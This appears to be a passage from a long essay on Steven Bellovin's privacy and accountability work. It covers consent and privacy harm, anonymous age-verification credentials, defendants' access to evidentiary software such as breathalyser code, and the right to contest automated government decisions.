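In *Protecting Privacy Differently*, a short essay published days after his comments, Bellovin (2018) ranked his proposals by how soon they might be possible. He proposed relying on new rules for content embedded in web pages until use controls are ready, and then on use controls until researchers develop something better. He also wanted Congress to clarify the FTC's authority over privacy violations. In the comments, he complained that the agency generally cannot impose civil penalties and that any fine must reflect consumers' losses, which are often small compared with the company's profits. He suggested that the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, begin by studying what could replace notice and consent.

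If notice and consent has to stay, Bellovin would make two changes. Companies would have to describe their practices in a short standard format, like a nutrition label. Website operators would also have to disclose the policies of every company whose content they embed, because they can in principle control what appears on their pages and visitors cannot. Software could then pass the site's terms to advertisers, who would have to comply with them.

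There is some evidence that better notices are possible. Joel Reidenberg and colleagues, whom Bellovin cites, found that privacy policies were significantly less vague where regulation governed them. In a PLSC paper, Sarah Rajtmajer and Brett Frischmann defend "demonstrably informed consent", a legal standard that they would put into practice by deliberately adding friction to a website's design, and they have been testing ways to do this. But in another PLSC paper, Matthew Kugler and colleagues built a mock video streaming site and told people to choose the options that protected their privacy, and the participants still could not fully resist designs meant to steer them the other way. Clearer notices can help people who face a few important decisions, but they do much less for someone who faces hundreds. *SoK* (2023), a review of computer science research on internet privacy law, found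 a strong case for moving beyond systems that leave people to manage their own privacy.

Other critics of consent would drop it more completely than Bellovin does. In *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, Bambauer (2024) calls consent for each use "utterly impractical in the AI era", an objection that also applies to Bellovin's use categories. She would have the law define zones of privacy and safe harbours that apply whether or not anyone consents. According to Schneier (2026), in *Protecting Privacy in an AI Era*, the law professor Daniel Solove would regulate data companies more like makers of food and drugs. His measures include strict limits on the data that companies hold and liability for harmful algorithms. Stanford HAI's *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era* (2024) recommends that data collection no longer be the default.

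Opponents of such limits argue that they would prevent discoveries nobody has yet thought to look for. Nicklas Lundblad, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis, wants to let organisations collect data for exploration and to regulate harm to people's autonomy instead. Ben-Shahar, in *Data's Benefits*, complains that privacy law largely overlooks what data does for society. Bellovin's own example supports them. Nobody giving an aptitude test in 1960 could have asked for consent to a 2018 study of Alzheimer's, and a rule requiring the testers to delete the scores after their first use would have made the study impossible. Bellovin's maxim about preventing abuse through deletion does not account for this lost research.

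### What counts as harm

Regulating harm requires agreeing on what counts as harm, and Bellovin wants a wider definition than the FTC's test of substantial injury. He cites two students whose parents learned that they were gay because a friend had added them to a Facebook group. Both had tried to hide some of their activity from their parents with Facebook's privacy settings. They lost no money, but the disclosure badly damaged their family relationships.

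His argument is partly circular, because it starts from Westin's idea of privacy as control, which already makes every unwanted disclosure a violation. He also argues that this control is no longer possible, which would make nearly everyone a victim all the time. A regulator would still have to distinguish the students' case from a mildly annoying advertisement.

Bellovin has admitted that privacy advocates struggle to explain what is wrong with excessive collection and often fall back on the "creepiness factor". Technology Liberation Front's *On Creepiness as the Standard of Review in Privacy Debates* (2011) objects that creepiness is not harm, and that anyone who takes harm seriously must also count the benefits of a service. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm*, Ryan Calo draws a more useful distinction between subjective harm, which is the distress of feeling watched, and objective harm,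 which is the unexpected or forced use of information against someone. The students suffered an objective harm, so the law could recognise their injury without compensating everyone who feels uneasy. Targeted advertising is harder to classify because, as *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025) notes, it consists of many small violations over time.

Bellovin and Shreya Kochar try to measure such injuries in "Quantifying Creepiness", due to appear in 2027. They presented it in 2025 as "Beyond Creepiness". Their summary for PLSC explains that people must show harm to sue in federal court, which is difficult after a privacy breach. They combined a new privacy model with synthetic data, surveys and machine learning, and concluded that the harm exists.

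Their subtitle refers to "predictive privacy", a term that Sarah Radway, Bellovin's co-author on the census study, had used for a model of the harm a dataset could do. In *Predictive Privacy*, she considers what someone could infer by combining a dataset with other sources. Suppose a company gives an advertiser a list of purchase numbers and buyers' incomes, without names. If public product reviews show the same purchase numbers next to reviewers' names, the advertiser can work out what each reviewer earns. Radway argues that the harm accumulates, and that it depends on whose data it is and who sees it. For example, revealing someone's sexuality may be life-threatening in some countries.

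A measure like this could help a regulator compare datasets before a company releases them. It would be less useful in court, where a judge must decide whether a particular person was injured. A survey can show that most people would mind a disclosure, but not that it injured the plaintiff.

### Proving age without giving a name

One way to apply Bellovin's maxim is to design systems that never receive the sensitive data. In his 2018 comments, he described credentials that show what people are allowed to do without showing who they are, much as cash lets someone buy things without a credit check. Age checks are an obvious use. Several countries and US states require websites to verify visitors' ages, and the Supreme Court upheld such a requirement for adult content in 2025. An adult site that checks ages by collecting identity documents creates a list of people who wanted to view pornography.

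Bellovin (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, explains how to avoid creating that list with a protocol by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya. A user shows her passport or birth certificate to an identity provider, which issues her a primary credential. She can then get any number of subcredentials from the provider, each of which can carry a statement such as "over 18". When she uses one, her browser supplies a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is genuine, which reveals nothing else. Nobody can link one subcredential to another or to the primary credential.

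Most websites do not support the protocol, so Bellovin adds a step. The woman's browser uses a subcredential to log in to a certificate authority, which gives it an ordinary web certificate stating that she is over 18. Existing browsers and websites can handle these certificates. The authority must be independent of the identity provider, since together they might know enough to identify her. She also has to hide her internet address from them, for example with the Tor network.

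The cryptography works, but someone still has to check people's identity documents. Bellovin imagines Chris, a retired person in the rural United States who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child. Chris may need a birth certificate from another state and a lift of 80 kilometres or more to the office that issues photo IDs, and may have to explain to the child why the trip is necessary. Chris probably has no computer, and storing a private credential on a shared or library machine is risky. A country such as Estonia, where digital identity cards are compulsory, would have much less trouble.

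Identity providers also cost money. If websites pay, they will prefer cheap providers with few offices, so people like Chris will have to travel farther, and they will recover the cost through higher charges or more advertising. People who want to cheat will look for the provider that checks least carefully. Governments could regulate the providers, but a website in one country would have to decide whether to trust providers licensed in another. Inspectors would need logs, probably including names and the documents people presented, which would bring back some of the records the system was meant to avoid.

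Bellovin argues that most of these obstacles would affect any age check based on credentials, even one that offers no privacy. His paper is therefore a stronger case against compulsory age checks in countries without universal digital identity cards than against privacy-preserving technology.

The protocol discourages people from lending out a subcredential because anyone who has its private key can work out the key to the primary credential. Many people won't care if the primary credential only proves age, so the deterrent works only if that credential also gives access to something valuable, such as a bank account. But providers must be able to revoke credentials in case someone steals them, and an authoritarian government could use the same power to shut a critic out of banking and social media at once.

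## The right to challenge automated decisions and software evidence

People who cannot control what data others hold about them may still be able to dispute how it is used. In 1967, Arthur Miller argued that people should be able to see and correct their files. Bellovin and his co-authors apply similar reasoning to software that produces evidence in criminal trials or decides who receives a benefit.

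### Bias that nobody intended

In January 2019, Bellovin wrote on the technology news site Ars Technica that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was "basically right" to say that facial recognition algorithms carry racial inequities into their results. Critics had mocked her on the grounds that algorithms are only mathematics. Bellovin's article, which Columbia Engineering reposted as *Yes, Algorithms Can Be Biased. Here's Why*, explains that a machine learning system reproduces the patterns in its training data, including ones its developers never noticed.

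Amazon found that a system it had built to screen job applications marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon made the system ignore those terms but could not be sure that it would not discriminate in other ways. Bellovin sees the same danger in mortgage lending. He doubts that any major US lender uses race in its credit scores, but many other facts about a borrower correlate with race.

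Bellovin concedes that human decision-makers are biased too, but he would still demand less bias from software, because people trust computer output too readily and a computer can make errors much faster than a clerk. Developers could not yet make these systems produce explanations for their decisions, so he recommended choosing training data more carefully and testing for disparate impact, which means checking whether the results fall more heavily on one group than another.

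A test like this could have exposed Amazon's problem. But it compares groups, and a system that treats men and women equally well on average will still reject some people by mistake. A rejected applicant needs a way to challenge her own result.

### The code behind the evidence

The stakes are higher when an automated result helps to convict someone. In February 2009, Bellovin reported in his blog post *More on Access to Alcohol Breath Tester Source Code* that a Minnesota appeals court had refused to let drivers see a breathalyser's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote. In 2020 he wrote *Seeking the Source* with Blaze, Landau and Brian Owsley, a law professor and former magistrate judge. They argue that defendants have a constitutional right to examine evidentiary software, meaning software whose output is used as evidence in court.

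Their main example is *State v. Chun* (2008), in which twenty New Jersey drivers challenged a breathalyser called the Alcotest 7110. The machine takes two readings of each breath, one with infrared light and one with an electrochemical reaction. If the first two breaths give readings too far apart, the driver gives a third, and the machine should then use all six readings. The New Jersey Supreme Court found that a programming error made the machine ignore one of them, even if that reading was low and would have helped the driver. The error was a buffer overflow, which introductory programming courses teach students to avoid. It happens when a program writes data outside the space set aside for it.

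Outside examiners who studied the code also noticed that the machine averaged readings in an odd way. It averaged the first two, averaged that result with the third, and so on. Bellovin and his co-authors write that this gives the first reading the most weight, but it actually gives the most weight to the last. With four readings, the last counts for a half, the third for a quarter and the first two for an eighth each. The court did not object, because the later readings come from air deeper in the lungs, which better reflects the alcohol in the blood. It required changes to the machine but did not ban it. The case is good evidence that inspection finds mistakes and that a mistake in the code does not discredit every reading.

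Other kinds of software have gone wrong too. Carnivore, an FBI program for intercepting internet traffic, picked up emails from people whom agents had no authority to monitor. In a US Army general's court martial, commercial tools gave the wrong time for a phone app's deletion because they used the time the phone next started up. An expert's analysis of the phone changed the case, and the Army dropped the most serious charges. New York City's DNA software left some genetic locations out of its calculations without any notice to the user. A defence expert found this by reading the code, and also found signs that the program's behaviour had changed since its validation study.

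Manufacturers test their products, but they cannot try every possible input. One flaw in AT&T's telephone network appeared only when certain events happened within a hundredth of a second of each other. Some errors leave no visible trace. An encrypted version of Telnet, a program for logging in to remote computers, usually used the same key for everyone, yet its output looked properly scrambled.

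The article also relies on a mathematical result that no single method can find every failure in every program. Engineers can still prove that a particular program meets its specification, the description of what it should do, and they have done so for some important software. But the specification may be wrong. In one study, 22 of 50 security flaws came from mistakes in the requirements or specifications. If a breathalyser's designers never considered what it should do when the battery runs low, proving that it follows their design will not correct the omission.

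Bellovin and his co-authors therefore want adversarial audits, in which experts working for the defence look for faults. Programmers tend to overlook their own errors, and colleagues with the same training often miss them too. Voting machines are the best-documented precedent. California hired independent teams to examine machines that had already been certified, and the teams found serious weaknesses in every system.

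### Why courts usually refuse, and a possible test

Defendants have seldom obtained the code. Many rely on *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), which requires prosecutors to hand over evidence favourable to the accused. Courts often answer that the prosecutor does not have the manufacturer's code, or that the defendant has not shown it would help, though a defendant can hardly show this without seeing the code.

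The four authors rely more on defendants' Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not submit a laboratory's certificate that a powder was cocaine without letting the defence question the analyst. The authors argue that the real expert in a breathalyser case is the software, since the police officer only reports its result. A New York appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2019, partly because the DNA program's creator had testified. The authors reply that a programmer knows only what he meant the program to do. New York's highest court upheld the ruling in 2022. Treating code as a witness stretches a right designed for people who make statements. The simpler argument is that a conviction should not depend on a measurement nobody outside the company can check.

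Their proposed test relies only on that simpler argument. It adapts a standard that the computer scientist Ronald Rivest devised for elections, where officials can count paper ballots by hand if they doubt the machine. If the prosecution keeps the relevant inputs and discloses everything needed to recalculate the result, the defence can check it without seeing the code. Otherwise, the defence should be able to examine the software. Most states do not keep breath samples, so a breathalyser will usually fail this test.

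Governments would make access possible by refusing to pay for or use a product until the vendor delivered the source code for that version. Defence experts would need to run the program as well as read its code, and they would also need the training data if the program used machine learning.

Vendors object that the code is a trade secret. Bellovin and his co-authors accept that publishing it is unrealistic and suggest protective orders like those in patent cases, under which experts work on computers without an internet connection and cannot take copies. In *State v. Peters* (2011), the manufacturer set its own terms, offering a defence expert access at its Kentucky headquarters if he destroyed his computer's hard drive afterwards. He refused, fearing that the agreement put his law licence at risk, and the Montana Supreme Court held that the company had offered reasonable access. To keep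 vendors from dictating such conditions, judges have to set the terms of protective orders themselves.

Access to the code also does little for a defendant who has nobody to analyse it. Donald West, an Oregon driver too poor to hire an expert, asked the state to pay for one to analyse a breathalyser's code. The trial court refused, and in 2012 an appeals court rejected his challenge, calling the request a fishing expedition. A lawyer with money must still find a suitable expert and overcome people's trust in computer output. Bellovin and his co-authors acknowledge that many defendants could not afford an audit, but reply that the same is true of other rights. One audit could still help many defendants if their lawyers shared the findings, since the same machine tests thousands of drivers.

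### What it takes to contest a decision

Government agencies use software in many decisions that never reach a criminal court. In January 2024, Bellovin helped organise a workshop on such systems with Landau, the lawyer and former PCLOB member James Dempsey, and the Microsoft researcher Ece Kamar. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". They count the people, data and policies involved as part of the system, along with the software.

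Contestability requires more than transparency or an explanation. An agency could publish its code, but few benefit claimants could read it. It could also clearly tell a claimant that she scored too low, but give her no chance to argue that the score measures the wrong thing. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, a summary of the recommendations, describes both a right to know the reason for a decision and an opportunity to challenge it in a way that suits the person's abilities and circumstances.

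The four authors list five ways in which a decision can go wrong:

1. The developers trained the system on inaccurate, biased or irrelevant data.
2. The software does not correctly apply the law or policy.
3. The information about the individual is wrong, incomplete or irrelevant.
4. An official misunderstands the system's recommendation.
5. The system works as designed but relies on probabilities, so it gets some cases wrong.

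Each kind of error calls for a different challenge. A claimant can correct her own age or income, but she cannot discover from her file that the developers trained the system on the wrong population. The fifth kind is especially hard to challenge because an official who looks for a fault will not find one, so an appeal will help only if someone decides the case afresh.

### One cut in home care

Suppose a disabled woman in Arkansas receives home care through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The state introduces software to calculate how much care people need, and it cuts her hours.

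The basic right to challenge an automated decision comes from *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the starting point of Bellovin's 2024 slides, *Contestability*. New York City had stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that people in his position must be able to see the evidence against them, dispute it and state their case in person, since many could not prepare a written argument or afford a lawyer. A notice of an automated decision should therefore tell the person affected that software contributed to it, how the software reached the result and what they would have to prove to change it.

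An automated decision can be wrong because the software used a false record. In *Barry v. Lyon* (2016), Michigan had denied Walter Barry assistance because a database showed an outstanding felony warrant, and state law barred "fleeing felons" from receiving benefits. The database was wrong, and a federal appeals court held that the state had denied him due process. The system did not use artificial intelligence, but Bellovin argues that a claimant's rights do not depend on how sophisticated the computer is.

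The fault may instead lie in the formula that the state applies to everyone. In 2017, the Arkansas Supreme Court ruled that state officials had not given the public proper notice of a new method for allocating home care. Landau and her co-authors want agencies to notify the public before they adopt a system, and also to notify each person whose case it affects. Early notice would let disabled people and their lawyers object to a formula before thousands of people lost care.

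At the hearing, the woman might explain that she needs two hours to get out of bed. This should matter, because the legal standard is medical necessity. But workshop participants described judges who asked only whether the assessor had entered the answers correctly. In one assessment, only 60 of the 286 questions affected the result, so a claimant had to find an error in one of those 60 without knowing which they were. In *Challenging the Machine*, the full workshop report, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) call this replacement of the legal test by the algorithm "criteria displacement". The recommendations would let the woman present any evidence relevant to medical necessity, including facts the software did not use.

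She would also need the state to reproduce the decision. If the state has updated the software without keeping the old version, nobody can check how it calculated her hours. The recommendations require agencies to keep records of each version and its settings. They also tell agencies to choose a method that affected people or their representatives can understand, and to plan from the start how to abandon a system that people cannot effectively challenge. Many appeals may be a sign that a system needs to be redesigned or shut down.

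Agencies buy many of these systems, so the authors want contracts to require contestability and to stop vendors from using trade secrets to block challenges. Idaho, for example, cut disabled residents' Medicaid budgets with a formula it called a trade secret, and residents sued in 2012. Their lawyers had to fight for the formula and then for the data behind it, and spent tens of thousands of dollars on experts. A court ruled in 2016 that the system violated due process, but in 2023 the state was still trying to withhold the manual for the replacement system.

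Sending every case to a human reviewer would not be enough. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment insurance fraud. A later review found that 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings MiDAS made without human involvement were wrong. Among another 22,589 cases in which people had some involvement, the error rate was still 44%. For this reason, the recommendations also cover software that only advises officials. If a loan officer must reject everyone with a credit score below a fixed number, the score effectively determines the decision.

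Even with these safeguards, the woman would still need help. Arkansas had one legal aid lawyer for every 18,000 people who qualified, and, according to the workshop report, fewer than 5% of appeals like hers succeed. The recommendations would simplify procedures but not provide lawyers.

### Does an understandable system have to be less accurate?

Landau, Dempsey and the science writer Robert Pool wrote the workshop report's summary of the discussion. The report accepts that agencies might make more mistakes if they insist on understandable systems. A complex model may find patterns that a simple one misses, but people may be unable to follow how it uses them.

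Whether a simple model is less accurate depends on the task. The report describes a model that predicts strokes from the records of 12,586 patients. Although it could draw on 4,418 medical factors, it produced a short list of rules. One rule gave patients over 60 with paralysis on one side a 58.9% risk of stroke. According to the report, the model was both more accurate and easier to understand than competing machine learning systems. An assessment of home-care needs consists of answers to set questions, so a simple model may do well there too, but it would probably do worse at recognising faces.

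A model can also score well in tests and be dangerous to use. One system learned a rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than those without it. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care. A doctor who can read the rule will spot the problem, which can't be seen from an accuracy score.

Agencies could keep the complex model and use a second program to explain its results. But these explanations are simplifications that may not match how the model works, and researchers have manipulated them to hide a model's reliance on race. Another approach is to tell people what would have changed the result, such as a higher income for someone refused a loan. This does little to help a person who cannot change the relevant fact, and it does not show that the decision was right.

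Landau and her co-authors say that where people have a right to challenge a decision, agencies should not use techniques incompatible with that right. This argument is most persuasive for denials and accusations, and weaker if software only speeds up approvals. For example, the Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to identify disability claims that are very likely to succeed. A claimant whom the model overlooks may wait longer, but she still gets the ordinary review.

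### Keeping records without keeping everything

Bellovin writes in his slides that access to source code "is not sufficient, though it may be necessary". *Seeking the Source* has a different emphasis, mainly because it concerns different software. A breathalyser follows steps that its programmers wrote, so an expert can look for mistakes in them. A machine learning system's code may contain no mistakes and still reveal little about why the system rejected someone, because the rule came from the training data. Bellovin concludes that the law requires a process for contesting decisions, which code cannot provide.

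He also notes in the slides that the training data may contain other people's private information. The recommendations call for governments to document their training data fully, and a challenger may need to examine the records themselves. This conflicts with his maxim that data which does not exist cannot be abused, and he does not resolve the problem in the slides.

Separating the purposes removes part of the conflict. To reproduce the Arkansas woman's result, the state needs her answers, the version of the software and the settings it had after training, but not the records of the people whose data trained the software. The state could keep her file until the time for appeals ran out and then delete it.

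Her lawyers would need more if they argued that the training data left out people with her condition. A summary of who was in the dataset might be enough. If not, a court could let an expert inspect the records under a protective order, as Bellovin and his co-authors proposed for source code. The synthetic data he studied in 2019 could also help, but it is least reliable for people with rare conditions, who may have the strongest reasons to complain. Some conflict between privacy and accountability would remain, because a state that had deleted the training records could not use them to answer a question nobody had asked earlier.

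Explanations can create a privacy risk. The workshop report cites research showing that an attacker can use a system's advice to rejected applicants to extract sensitive information about the people in its training data. Agencies would have to limit what they disclose to strangers while still telling claimants enough to appeal.

### What federal agencies must offer

The recommendations addressed a government that had begun to make rules on the subject. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set out a policy for the safe use of AI. In March 2024 the White House budget office followed it with memo M-24-10, which required agencies to tell people when AI was likely to affect them and, where practicable, let them appeal to a human. The memo fell short of the binding standards Landau and her co-authors wanted because individuals could not enforce it in court.

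President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In April 2025, the budget office replaced the memo with M-25-21, which encourages agencies to adopt AI faster but keeps some safeguards for "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about access to government benefits. Agencies must test these systems before using them, assess their effects and monitor them. They must also give affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these safeguards in place.

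The new memo dropped the separate requirement to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them. This weakens the right to appeal, since a woman who does not know that software cut her hours will not think to question it. No White House memo can remove her rights under the Constitution and the laws governing her benefits. *Goldberg* entitles her to see the evidence behind the cut, but she may have to go to court to establish that this includes the software.
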